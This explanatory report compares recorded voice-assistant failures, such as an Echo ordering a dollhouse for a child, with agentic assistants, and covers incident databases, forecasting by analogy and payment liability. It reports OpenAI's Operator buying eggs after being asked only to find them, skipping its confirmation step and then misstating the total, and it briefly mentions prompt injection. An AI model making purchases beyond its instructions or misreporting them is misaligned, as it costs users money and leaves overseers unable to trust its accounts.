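# What the recorded failures of voice assistants predict about agentic AI assistants

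## How did voice assistants work, and how do agentic assistants differ?

A voice assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests, such as playing a song, setting a timer, switching off a lamp or ordering batteries. From about 2014, Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant, Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana spread to millions of homes, mostly in smart speakers, which are loudspeakers with microphones and an internet connection. They all worked by matching what a person said to one of a fixed set of commands.

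Since 2025, a different kind of program, the agentic assistant or agent, has taken on the same tasks. It runs on a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The user gives the agent a goal in ordinary words, and it works out the steps and carries them out by itself, using websites, accounts and software.

Reporters, researchers, regulators and courts documented a decade of voice-assistant failures, while the public record of agents is barely two years old. Whether the earlier failures help predict how agents will fail depends a good deal on how much technology the two kinds of product share. They have more in common in how they take in speech than in what they do with it afterwards.

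### A spoken request, step by step

Alexa is a good example because Amazon has publicly described the whole path of a request. Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) traces one question, "Alexa, what is the weather in Menlo Park," from the speaker to the reply.

Amazon's Echo speaker continuously analyses the sound in the room, listening only for the acoustic pattern of its wake word, normally "Alexa". It does this on the device, holding a short stretch of audio in temporary memory and constantly overwriting it. When the pattern matches, a ring of light turns blue and the device starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers, beginning a fraction of a second before the wake word. The servers check for the wake word again, using software that needs more computing power than the speaker has. If they don't find it, they stop processing the audio, but it has already left the home.

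Next comes speech recognition, which turns the audio into several candidate sentences, each with a confidence score. (Amazon's list of candidates for this question includes "watt is the weather in menlo park".) The best-scoring sentence goes on to language understanding, and here the system makes the choice that defines the whole design. It assigns the sentence to an intent, meaning one of the fixed actions it can perform, in this case the one for weather. Then it fills in the intent's slots, the blanks that the action needs: a place, which it converts to the code 94025, and a time, today. The Amazon engineers Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Just ASK*, compare an intent to a function in a computer program and the slots to the function's parameters. In that notation the question comes out as

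`Weather(location = 94025, time = today)`

and the weather function sees nothing else of what the person said.

The function looks up the forecast and composes a reply as text, a speech synthesiser turns the text into audio, and the speaker plays it. The exchange usually ends there. If the function needs more information, as when a person asks for a timer without giving a length, the microphone stream opens again for the answer.

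Amazon wrote some of these functions itself and, from June 2015, let outside developers publish others as voice skills, add-ons that a user opens by saying their names. The developer supplied the name, a list of intents, sample phrases for each intent and the address of a web server. Amazon built a small recognition model from the sample phrases and, after some vetting, listed the skill in its store. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens when a user says "Alexa, open daily quotes". Amazon's servers do all the speech recognition and matching, then send the skill's server a short structured message. The skill never receives the recording or any words that fit none of its intents. Its server returns text, which Alexa reads out in the same voice it uses for everything else.

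Amazon has published a sample of such a message for developers. It contains the name of the intent, the slot values and a user ID that differs from skill to skill, so two developers could not tell from their IDs that they shared a customer. The store grew quickly. Kumar and colleagues reported that it had over 25,000 skills in November 2017, and Lentzsch and colleagues found 90,194 different skills across seven national stores in January 2020.

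The other assistants worked in much the same way. According to *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020), speakers running Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri and Cortana all process sound locally, are triggered by a wake word, and rely on a cloud service to interpret what follows. Google and Microsoft also released kits for outside developers, which Kumar and colleagues say followed similar design principles to Amazon's.

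The fixed list of functions limited both what voice assistants could do and what their mistakes could do. A misheard sentence could trigger the wrong function, but only one that someone had already written. Mistakes could still cause harm, because some functions placed orders or unlocked doors, but a cautious person could in principle have read the list to see what a mistake might trigger.

### One errand through an agent

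Operator, which OpenAI released as a preview in January 2025 and later folded into ChatGPT, was an early agent that worked in a web browser. A user might type "find a cheap dozen eggs." The model then runs a loop, which OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides into perception, reasoning and action. The software takes a screenshot of the browser, and the model writes out its reasoning about the next step based on the current and earlier screenshots. The model then clicks, scrolls or types with a virtual mouse and keyboard. The loop repeats with a new screenshot until the model determines that the task is complete or that it needs the user's input.

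The agent can look for eggs even though nobody wrote a function for finding them. In the first turn of the loop it might open a grocery site, and in the next it might type "eggs" into the search box. The model receives the results page as a new screenshot and reads the prices. It may also sort them or open a second shop to compare. If a postcode pop-up appears, the next screenshot shows it and the model deals with it then. If the user has saved a login for the shop, the agent is now working inside an account with a delivery address and a payment card.

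The request also doesn't specify whether "find" includes buying, or whether "cheap" refers to the shelf price or the price with delivery. A voice assistant would not have reached these questions. It would have matched the words to something like a product search, with "eggs" in a slot, and ignored "cheap" unless a developer had made a slot for it. An agent has to resolve both questions, either by interpreting the request or by asking the user. OpenAI trained its model to ask for the user's approval before steps with outside effects, such as submitting an order or sending an email. Operator required the user to watch on especially sensitive sites, including email, and at launch it declined some tasks outright, including banking transactions.

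Besides clicking through screens, an agent can use APIs as tools. These are programming interfaces through which many services accept requests directly from other software. When Amazon rebuilt Alexa around language models, it enabled the models to make several API calls in sequence. In Amazon's example, a user asks Alexa to make a lunch reservation and tell a friend about it, and Alexa books the table and then texts the friend. If a company has no suitable API, the rebuilt Alexa can navigate the company's website instead.

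Amazon admitted in the same announcement that language models are unpredictable and often give different answers to the same question, which is a problem when an assistant controls the heating. Its remedy was to tie the models to outside information and defined services. The model still chooses which services to call and in what order, so it can combine them in far more ways than the old intents allowed.

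### The two designs compared

| | Voice assistant | Agentic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A wake word or a button | A spoken or typed request; in some products also a schedule, a price change or an incoming message |
| How it interprets words | Matches them to an intent and fills the slots | A language model reads the request together with earlier conversation and the pages it opens |
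| Which actions it can take | Functions that the maker or a skill's developer wrote in advance | Whatever its tools can reach: websites, connected services, sometimes files and system commands |
| How long it runs unattended | Seconds, usually for one request and one reply | As long as the task takes; recurring tasks may have no end date |
| What it remembers | Settings, past requests and orders | Also preferences, notes, documents and earlier conversations, which it applies to new tasks |
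| Whose credentials it holds | The owner's payment and address settings, plus accounts linked to single skills | The same, plus any account the user has signed it into |

Real products blur some of these distinctions, especially the first. Alexa+, the rebuilt version of Alexa, still waits for a wake word, and Amazon's servers still check it a second time. But when people join Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets them continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. In 2018, owners could choose whether to turn this mode on. On some Echo devices with screens, a person who is in view of the camera and facing the screen can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*.

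A less visible change is in how much of its memory Alexa shares with skills. The older Alexa kept recordings and purchase histories and used them to personalise some answers, but it passed a skill only the request, an ID, and details such as an address if the customer had agreed. With Alexa+, Amazon may also pass on relevant material from other conversations. Amazon's example is a customer who asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, where Alexa may tell the skill about earlier talk of snorkelling gear and beaches.

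Running unattended is the feature with the least precedent in the older products. An Echo could wake its owner at seven or run a preset routine, but the owner had fixed the steps in advance. When Amazon (2025) introduced Alexa+, its main example was getting a broken oven repaired. The assistant finds a repairer on the home-services site Thumbtack, signs in, arranges the visit and reports back, with "no need to supervise or intervene". It makes several decisions that the owner used to make, including which repairer to let into the house.

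### The products in late 2026

Alexa+ is the largest product bridging the two designs. It costs $19.99 a month in the United States and is free with Prime, Amazon's membership scheme. By July 2026 it was open to everyone in the United States and Canada, with early access in eight other countries. Amazon says there are more than 600 million Alexa devices worldwide. In October Amazon (2026) said that hundreds of millions of people use "the new Alexa experiences", a phrase that could cover more than Alexa+ on a speaker. In the same announcement, Amazon introduced a speaker with a camera that can recognise a cereal box and help the owner reorder the cereal. Older devices that cannot run Alexa+ still use the original Alexa, so both designs are in use at once, presumably sometimes in the same house.

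Alexa for Shopping is the version inside Amazon's shop. It launched in the US on May 13, 2026, replacing Rufus, Amazon's earlier shopping chatbot. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported that customers need neither a Prime membership nor an Echo to use it. It launched in Canada in November, according to MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026).

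The assistant now handles more than 100 kinds of task, many of them routine, such as skipping a subscription delivery or chasing a refund. A customer can also tell it to buy headphones when they are 30% off, and Amazon says it will check the price regularly and complete the purchase with the default payment method. Amazon's Buy For Me feature places orders at other companies' shops, using the payment and delivery details Amazon already holds. Scheduled Actions can restock a cart with pet food every month but leave the checkout to the customer.

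*Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Amazon's count, more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the twelve months to October 2026. That total must include people who first used it when it was called Rufus. The article also covers a dispute over who gets to run agents in Amazon's shop. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's general-purpose agent, which works across many retailers. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts that few customers do much shopping through outside agents yet because the experience is still poor. Jassy has an obvious interest in that being true, but it fits the general picture, in which most people meet an agent as a new version of something they already had.

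Similarly, Google announced in August 2025 that Gemini for Home would replace Google Assistant on its speakers and smart displays, and it opened early access that October. People still begin with "Hey Google", but a Gemini model interprets what follows, so one sentence can include several instructions or an exception, such as turning off every light except the one in the bedroom.

OpenClaw, which comes from outside this lineage, is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers and talk to through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. A reference page titled *OpenClaw* dates its launch to late January 2026 and gives it 373,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by May. Stars work like bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. For setup, freeCodeCamp lists a computer that stays on, a paid key to a language model, a linked WhatsApp account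 and some comfort with typed commands.

Its loop resembles Operator's, with different tools. According to The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture*, the program loads the conversation and its stored notes, calls the model, runs any tools the model requests, saves the results, and then replies or deliberately sends no reply. The tools include the browser, the file system and the command line. Its memory is a set of ordinary text files on the owner's disk. A timer also starts the agent at intervals to check its task list, so it can begin work without a new message.

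Outsiders can extend OpenClaw with agent skills, which differ from Alexa's skills despite the shared name. A voice skill runs on its developer's server and receives only an intent and some slots. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that the agent loads and follows with its user's access rights. According to the OpenClaw project's README, tools in the main session run directly on the owner's machine unless the owner sets up a sandbox to isolate them from the rest of the machine.

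## What does the record of failures contain, and what can be predicted from it?

The evidence of voice-assistant failures is scattered across news stories, a public database of AI incidents, laboratory tests, audits of skill stores, regulators' complaints and lawsuits, with no central register. News stories can establish that a smart speaker once ordered something by mistake, but rarely how often this happens. Laboratory tests can measure how often errors occur, but only under the conditions the researchers chose.

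### What each source can show

The public learned about most of the famous failures from reporters, who could name the family, the device and the consequences. The reporters seldom saw the device's logs, so the manufacturer usually explained what went wrong.

The AI Incident Database collects such stories. Its editors define an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). One entry can cover several events. Incident 34, *Amazon Alexa Responding to Environmental Inputs*, gathers 35 reports of at least four separate events. They include a Texas six-year-old's dollhouse order, a San Diego news broadcast that set off viewers' speakers, a Super Bowl commercial, and a British advertisement that led an Echo to try to order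 cat food. More than half of the reports retell the Texas and San Diego stories.

The entry also contains mistakes. It dates everything to January 1, 2018, although the reports it lists discuss commercials from two different Super Bowls. Its summary attributes the whale sounds to Alexa, but one of those reports attributes them to Google Home. The entry rates the severity as "negligible", which seems fair for a family with an unwanted dollhouse, but it includes no estimate of how many speakers the San Diego broadcast set off.

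The number of reports in an entry is a poor guide to how much an incident mattered. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents and found between 1 and 58 reports for each. Often a single prolific submitter had added most of them. One such submitter described stopping the search when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out. In an early agent failure, OpenAI's Operator bought groceries after its user had asked only for a price comparison. The AI Incident Database's entry on it, *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol*, rests on a single newspaper article. The Alexa events have 35 times as many reports, but this does not mean they were 35 times as important.

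For agents, the lack of technical detail is a bigger problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. The Operator entry records that the purchase went through without the required approval, but not which step of the loop failed.

Laboratory measurements give better estimates of how often failures occur. Dubois and colleagues, for example, played television programmes to smart speakers and counted the misactivations, the times a device woke although nobody had said its wake word. This gives a rate per hour of television, which doesn't convert directly into mistakes per household because a real home has other voices, other rooms and long silences.

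In a store audit, researchers collect the add-ons on offer or submit deliberately faulty ones to test the store's vetting. Lentzsch and colleagues counted Alexa's skills in one such audit. Researchers can learn from an audit how many bad add-ons were available, but usually not whether anyone opened one.

Regulators can demand internal documents, and their complaints sometimes expose practices that no outsider could have observed. Class actions can also expose such practices if they reach the exchange of evidence. But both begin as one side's allegations, and a settlement usually ends the case before a court tests them. Companies typically settle without admitting anything, as Apple did over Siri's recordings. The sum they pay is a bad measure of harm because it depends on the number of claimants, the penalties in the law and the cost of a trial.

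### Odd stories and missing denominators

Unusual failures are more likely to be recorded than ordinary ones. A six-year-old who orders a dollhouse makes the news, while an adult who receives the wrong batteries returns them without reporting the mistake. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, record it and report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. These losses compound, so if each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it (an invented figure), only one in 64 would enter the database.

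Other collections are skewed in the same way. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources favour sudden, legally visible and alarming events over harms that build up slowly, such as dependency. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), databases that rely on the media also over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. Amazon is such a company, yet *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found only 21 entries in the AI Incident Database naming it as the deployer, across all its AI systems.

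Logs from real homes suggest how many failures the record is missing. Mozilla described a study in which 170 owners of Alexa and Google Home speakers shared their command histories from 2015 to 2017, which contained 259,164 commands. About 11% of the Alexa items and 17% of the Google ones were requests that the device did not understand, or other conversation that it took for a command. The two companies log errors differently, so the percentages aren't quite comparable. Alexa users gave about 18 commands on each day they used the device, so they had roughly two failures per day of use. These were volunteers with early devices, and most of the failures probably only meant repeating a sentence. Even so, a similar rate across millions of homes would produce far more failures than the 21 entries in the record.

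A count of incidents also depends on how much people use the product. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that raw counts mix together. Put simply,

`recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded`

As an example, they estimate that conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the rate fell from 60% to about 33%. Over the same period, the number of matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. Someone judging the danger by the number of entries would have concluded that it had risen sixfold, when the chance of a bad answer had nearly halved. The percentages are approximate because the estimates depend on extending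 OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots.

Changes in public attention also complicate comparisons between decades. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that more incidents get reported when the public is interested in AI, while individual failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The dollhouse stories date from a time when talking speakers were a novelty. Agents are a novelty now, so a rise in reports about them partly reflects greater public interest.

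### How few people shopped by voice

Ownership figures for smart speakers are easy to find, but figures on how people used them are much scarcer. Tech Monitor put worldwide shipments at 6.5 million in 2016 and 166.2 million in 2020, and said a quarter of US households owned an Echo.

The best-known figure comes from The Information, a news site, which reported in August 2018 that only 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice so far that year. Its sources were two unnamed people who had seen Amazon's internal numbers. They also said that about 50 million devices were in use. Quartz, in *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice*, repeated the report's claim that 90% of those who tried buying by voice did not try again. Amazon told Quartz that it disagreed with the numbers but supplied no others.

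Surveys gave far higher figures. Voicebot's *The Information Says Alexa Struggles with Voice Commerce* (2018) cited several in which between 17% and 35% of smart-speaker owners shopped by voice. MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest ‘voice-commerce’ virtually nonexistent* mentioned one from 2017 in which 57% of respondents said they had ordered something through the device. Voicebot suggested that part of the gap could arise because the 2% covered only part of one year, and perhaps only one category of goods, and may have included countries where voice shopping was rarer. Owners may also have counted searching for a product as shopping. The low figure fits better with the command logs, in which music, search and device control were the most common uses, but nobody outside Amazon can determine which figure is right.

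Two per cent of 50 million is at most a million buyers, or fewer if many owners had several devices, while 17 per cent is 8.5 million. The same number of botched orders would mean an error rate over eight times higher with the first figure than with the second.

Low use is therefore a plausible reason why the record contains so few expensive mistakes in deliberate purchases, such as the wrong product or quantity. It explains less about accidental orders, because a speaker with purchasing switched on can take an order from a child or a television even if its owner has never bought anything by voice. Calculating the rate of accidental orders would require knowing how many such speakers there are and how much talk they pick up, and nobody has published those figures. Failures may also have caused some of the low use, since people who had a bad first experience had good reason to stop.

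Any protection that low use gave is probably shrinking. An Amazon director told Modern Retail that customers complete three times as many purchases on devices with Alexa+ as they did with the original Alexa (*Amazon says customers make three times more purchases using Alexa+ on devices*, 2026). Amazon has not given the starting number, so the total could still be small. But use is also growing beyond speakers. Retail Dive reported that interactions with Alexa for Shopping in the second quarter of 2026 were five times those of a year earlier. If the error rate per purchase stayed the same, the number of bad purchases would rise with use.

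### Three questions about a wrong alarm

An old failure helps to predict a new one only if the reasons for it still apply. Three questions test this:

1. Does the agent share the cause?
2. Is whatever kept the damage small still there?
3. Has anyone seen the failure in agents?

Suppose a person asks a smart speaker for an alarm at six fifteen and gets one at six fifty. The two times sound alike, and speech recognition scored the wrong candidate sentence higher, so the alarm function received 6:50. Agents that take spoken requests share this cause of failure, unlike those that take typed requests, but they may make the mistake less often if they know when the person normally gets up.

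The voice assistant's mistake did little damage because it affected a single alarm and the assistant normally repeated the time aloud, which gave the person a chance to correct it. An agent may repeat the time too. But if the person had also asked it to book a taxi for half an hour after the alarm and tell a colleague when to expect them, the wrong time would also affect a booking that costs money and a message that the colleague will rely on. The mistake would be easier to miss because the spoken summary would be longer.

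Evidence from agents in real use would answer the third question, but few people would report a late alarm, so an absence of reports would prove almost nothing. An absence of reports about unauthorised bank transfers would mean more, because victims have a reason to complain and a bank statement as evidence.

We can therefore predict that agents with microphones will sometimes set alarms for the wrong time, and that the consequences will be worse when other tasks depend on the alarm. If an agent that takes typed instructions makes the same mistake, the cause is something other than a misheard word, perhaps a time zone that it took from a calendar.

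### The case against predicting from analogy

This kind of reasoning is easy to abuse because agents' early failures are already public, and anyone searching the older record knows what to look for. A smart speaker that acted on a command from a television now looks like an obvious warning about prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that did not come from its user, such as text on a web page. In 2018, the same record could have supported a different prediction, such as that people would never let an assistant do their shopping.

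Resemblances are also easy to find and can be weak evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. These similarities were real but gave his conclusion very weak support. Alexa and an agent may share a brand, a speaker and a customer, but none of these causes a failure. They also differ enormously in capability. That difference could remove an old failure, because a language model can use context that a slot-filling system ignored, or make one much worse, because an agent can do much more.

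Analogy has modest experimental support as a forecasting method. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Other experts listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to the possible outcomes of the new one. An administrator then derived forecasts from their answers. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one. Conflicts between people differ greatly from software faults, and voice assistants are only one analogy. Still, the experiment suggests that writing the comparison down in a fixed form works better than relying on a general feeling of similarity.

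The best reply to the sceptic is that causes, unlike resemblances, can be checked one at a time. *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* starts from the philosopher Mary Hesse's principle that a sound analogy needs a causal link between the known similarities and the predicted one. Reid had no such link between moons and life. The alarm example has one, which an engineer could test by playing the same recordings to both systems.

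Differences can be informative too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a useful lesson, in reply to critics who often reject the comparison because the technologies are so unlike. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly defends historical cases as evidence for policymakers without claiming that AI companies will follow the path of the oil and tobacco industries. Both argue that we can learn from history, which is a weaker claim than that we can use it to forecast.

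Anyone checking causes must still decide how broadly to describe them. "The device accepts any voice that says the wake word" applies to a smart speaker responding to a television commercial, but not to an agent reading a web page. "The system does not reliably check who is giving the instruction" covers both, but it is so broad that it also covers a bank acting on a forged letter. The broad description supports a prediction that outsiders will try to give agents orders and that some will succeed. Estimating how often this will happen requires a narrower description, which the two systems don't share, so each has to be tested separately.

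## Why did assistants place orders nobody wanted, and who pays for them?

The best-known unwanted order by a voice assistant was for a dollhouse. Around New Year 2017, a six-year-old girl in Dallas asked her family's Echo Dot, a small Alexa speaker, to "play doll house with me and get me a doll house". According to the AI Incident Database, Alexa ordered one costing $150 to $170, along with four pounds of sugar cookies, and her parents paid for both. The family ate the cookies, gave the dollhouse away and began requiring a four-digit code for voice orders.

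The evidence that news coverage of the girl's order led to more orders is much thinner. On a San Diego morning show, the presenter Jim Patton remarked, "I love that little girl saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" Viewers complained that their own Echos had responded to him. *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* (Hackett, 2017) reported the station's statement that a number of devices placed orders. But the station also told The Verge, a technology news site, that "a handful" of viewers had described attempts to buy, and Patton did not think any of the purchases went through.

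The story grew as other outlets repeated it. One report in the database describes the station as inundated with complaints. Another quotes Patton as saying "Alexa, order me a dollhouse", a much more direct command than the sentence Hackett quotes.

Amazon's account of voice shopping at the time makes Patton's doubt plausible. Alexa would name a product and wait for a spoken "yes" before buying it. A child who wanted a dollhouse would say yes, but a television presenter would have moved on by then, so an Echo that heard him would probably have received no answer and placed no order.

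The database's summary of the British cat food story says that a commercial caused an Alexa device to order cat food, but the news reports say only that the device tried to. The device's owner complained to the advertising regulator, which cleared the commercial. Of the shopping stories in that entry, only the Texas one clearly ended with a charge and a delivery.

### Why a child could buy a dollhouse

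The speaker in Dallas did roughly what its designers intended. Amazon already had the parents' card and address, so an order needed no further details. Hackett also blames Amazon's decisions to turn on voice purchasing by default and not to have Echo devices distinguish between people's voices. Parents could add a four-digit code, but only if they knew about the setting.

Each of these choices makes sense for an adult who needs batteries, but together they let anyone within earshot spend the owner's money. Hackett notes that Amazon, which earns money from sales, had an obvious reason to prefer the default it chose.

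### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025 the columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and described the results in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025). He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. To search, Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services. Fowler did not think at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

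Operator found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart, another delivery service, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later his credit-card app alerted him to a purchase. The bill came to

`13.19 (eggs) + 7.99 (delivery) + 4.00 (service) + 3.00 (priority) + 3.00 (tip) + 0.25 (bag) = $31.43`

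Instacart may not have been a bad answer to Fowler's question, because reaching Mercato's minimum would have taken four cartons, or $23.96 before any delivery charge. Operator's mistake was placing the order. It declined an Instacart membership, so it was not simply accepting everything on the screen. It reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees.

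OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which were supposed to require the user's confirmation before any purchase. The company was still examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that Fowler's case was not the only one. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. Fowler's permission to add eggs to a basket may have made it unclear whether Operator should price the order or place it, but only OpenAI had the records to check.

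The case is unusually well documented for a $31 mistake. Fowler had his original request, an alert from his card company, the eggs and a statement from OpenAI. A screenshot of an agent reporting a purchase would be much weaker evidence, since Operator misstated the price of its own order by $11.75. A viral story about an agent's shopping spree therefore needs an order record or a card statement to support it.

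Several of the 2026 articles on who should pay for such purchases use invented examples, including a shirt, a hotel room and a surprise parcel. The examples help readers work out how a dispute would go, but they aren't evidence of how often agents buy the wrong thing.

### A wrong speaker, a wrong word or a step too far

An assistant can buy something unwanted because the wrong person gave the order, because it misheard the right person, or because it understood the request and went beyond it. The Dallas order came from the wrong person, a girl whom Alexa seems to have understood but who had no authority to spend $150. In San Diego the wrong person spoke too, and the devices may also have misheard him, since "ordered me a dollhouse" sounds very much like "order me a dollhouse".

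An agent that takes spoken requests in a shared room can still act on the wrong voice. Typed requests on a locked phone carry much less of this risk, at least from children and televisions. The damage stayed small in 2017 mostly because assistants asked for confirmation aloud before each purchase and few people shopped by voice. Some agents now skip that step by design. A customer who tells Alexa for Shopping to buy headphones when they are 30% off approves the purchase in advance, perhaps by weeks, so a mistaken instruction could go unnoticed until the parcel arrives.

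Agents that read screens can misread them, much as voice assistants mishear speech. Fowler also asked Operator to look for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. The page showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current plan. He noticed the error because $13 seemed far too low compared with the $68 he was paying. When he asked for the full price, Operator gave the right total and found that the introductory rate would later rise by $16. An agent allowed to switch plans by itself might have acted on the first reading.

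Operator apparently understood the request about eggs but went beyond it by buying them, and the voice-assistant record contains few similar failures. If Alexa matched a sentence to a product search, the search function could not place an order. Operator used the same virtual mouse to look at eggs and to pay for them. OpenAI had trained the model to stop and ask before buying, but nothing in the tool itself prevented the purchase. A similar failure is therefore possible wherever an agent has more access than its task requires.

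### Refunds when one company ran everything

During the voice-assistant years, people rarely argued over who should pay for these mistakes, because the sums were small and refunds were easy, though the three kinds of mistake might seem to call for different people to pay. After the dollhouse story, Amazon said that returns of physical products ordered through Alexa were free. Amazon had made the assistant, ran the shop, stored the card details and held the recording of the request, so a customer could complain to one company that had all the relevant records.

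American regulators had already dealt with a closely related problem. From 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought cases against Apple, Google and Amazon over purchases that children made inside apps, such as virtual coins in a free game. Apple asked parents for a password but then allowed further purchases for 15 minutes without asking again, and the FTC said Apple had not told parents about this window. Google's window lasted 30 minutes. Amazon's app store asked for no password when it began selling in-app items in 2011.

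Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and Google at least $19 million. Amazon fought the case and lost in April 2016, when a federal judge ruled that it had billed customers without their informed consent. In 2017 the two sides dropped their appeals, which allowed refunds on more than $70 million of charges.

In all three cases a member of the household pressed the button on the family's own device, yet the FTC held the company that sent the bill responsible. The FTC treated a charge as unfair unless the account holder had expressly agreed to it, and parents who typed in a password for one purchase had not thereby agreed to later ones.

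That principle seems to cover the dollhouse that Amazon's assistant ordered for a six-year-old less than a year after Amazon lost in court. It is harder to apply to the eggs, because one company's software made the mistake and another company sent the bill. Instacart received an order from a signed-in customer with a saved card and a correct address. OpenAI broke its promise to ask for confirmation, but it never charged Fowler for the eggs.

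### What counts as unauthorised after lending a login

The US Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. Someone has apparent authority if the cardholder's own behaviour makes them reasonably seem to have permission, even if the cardholder has privately told them not to use the card.

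The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and bank transfers. It does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. If a customer lends a nephew a debit card for petrol and he also buys a games console, the customer generally has no claim against the bank and has to settle the matter with the nephew.

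Both laws refer to use by a "person", and neither was written with software in mind. Still, signing an agent in to an account could be compared to lending someone a card, which might make it harder to dispute a purchase. A card company reviewing Fowler's order would have seen that it used his account, card and address, and that he had logged the agent in himself. A lawyer might also argue that he benefited from the order because he received the eggs. Fowler could reply that he had authorised only a search. Both arguments are reasonable, but $31.43 is too little to justify the cost of going to court.

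Banks appear to hold customers responsible for what their AI agents buy. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, reports that banks treat an agent like a person the customer has given a card to, so a wrong purchase still counts as authorised. "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility," said Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag. Kiplinger quotes no bank, and Painter wants agents to verify their users' identities repeatedly, which is close to what Nametag sells. The article names American Express as the only credit-card provider to offer protection against an agent's incorrect purchases.

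Sharing a password can also weaken a customer's complaint about a payment if the bank's terms forbid it, because the customer has to begin by admitting the breach. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, which draws on reporting by Axios, said in October 2026 that large American banks had detected outside agents operating in customers' accounts. In many cases the customers had given the agent their username and password, against the bank's terms of service.

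The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent." Such a program can form a binding contract even if nobody knew about the particular deal. The act also lets individuals cancel some orders made in error, for example by typing 11 instead of 1, if the other party's system gave them no chance to correct the mistake. They must report the mistake promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have used them.

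This exception covers a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software. In the egg case, the user's own software made the mistake, and Instacart had a checkout page where a human customer could have stopped. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) concludes more generally that existing rules on unauthorised transactions, cancellation and consumer payments offer only partial analogies for agents. In one of its examples, a customer asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected, though the agent has arguably done as it was told.

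### A shirt and three sets of records

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, works through an example with an easier instruction. A customer asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30, "but do not buy it", and the agent buys one anyway. The customer disputes the charge, and each company checks its records.

| Company | What its record contains | What the record lacks |
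|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | The instruction to find a shirt and not buy it | The retailer's and payment service's records of the sale |
| Retailer | An order through the customer's account | The instruction not to buy |
| Payment service | A charge to the customer | The task that led to the charge |

All three records can be accurate and the customer may still be unable to prove the case to the company that has the money, because of the kind of permission agents usually have. When someone connects an app to a shop, the shop commonly issues an access token, a piece of data that the app presents in place of a password. The token may be weeks old and cover everything from browsing to checkout. Today's instruction not to buy stays with the agent provider, so the retailer sees a valid token and ships the shirt.

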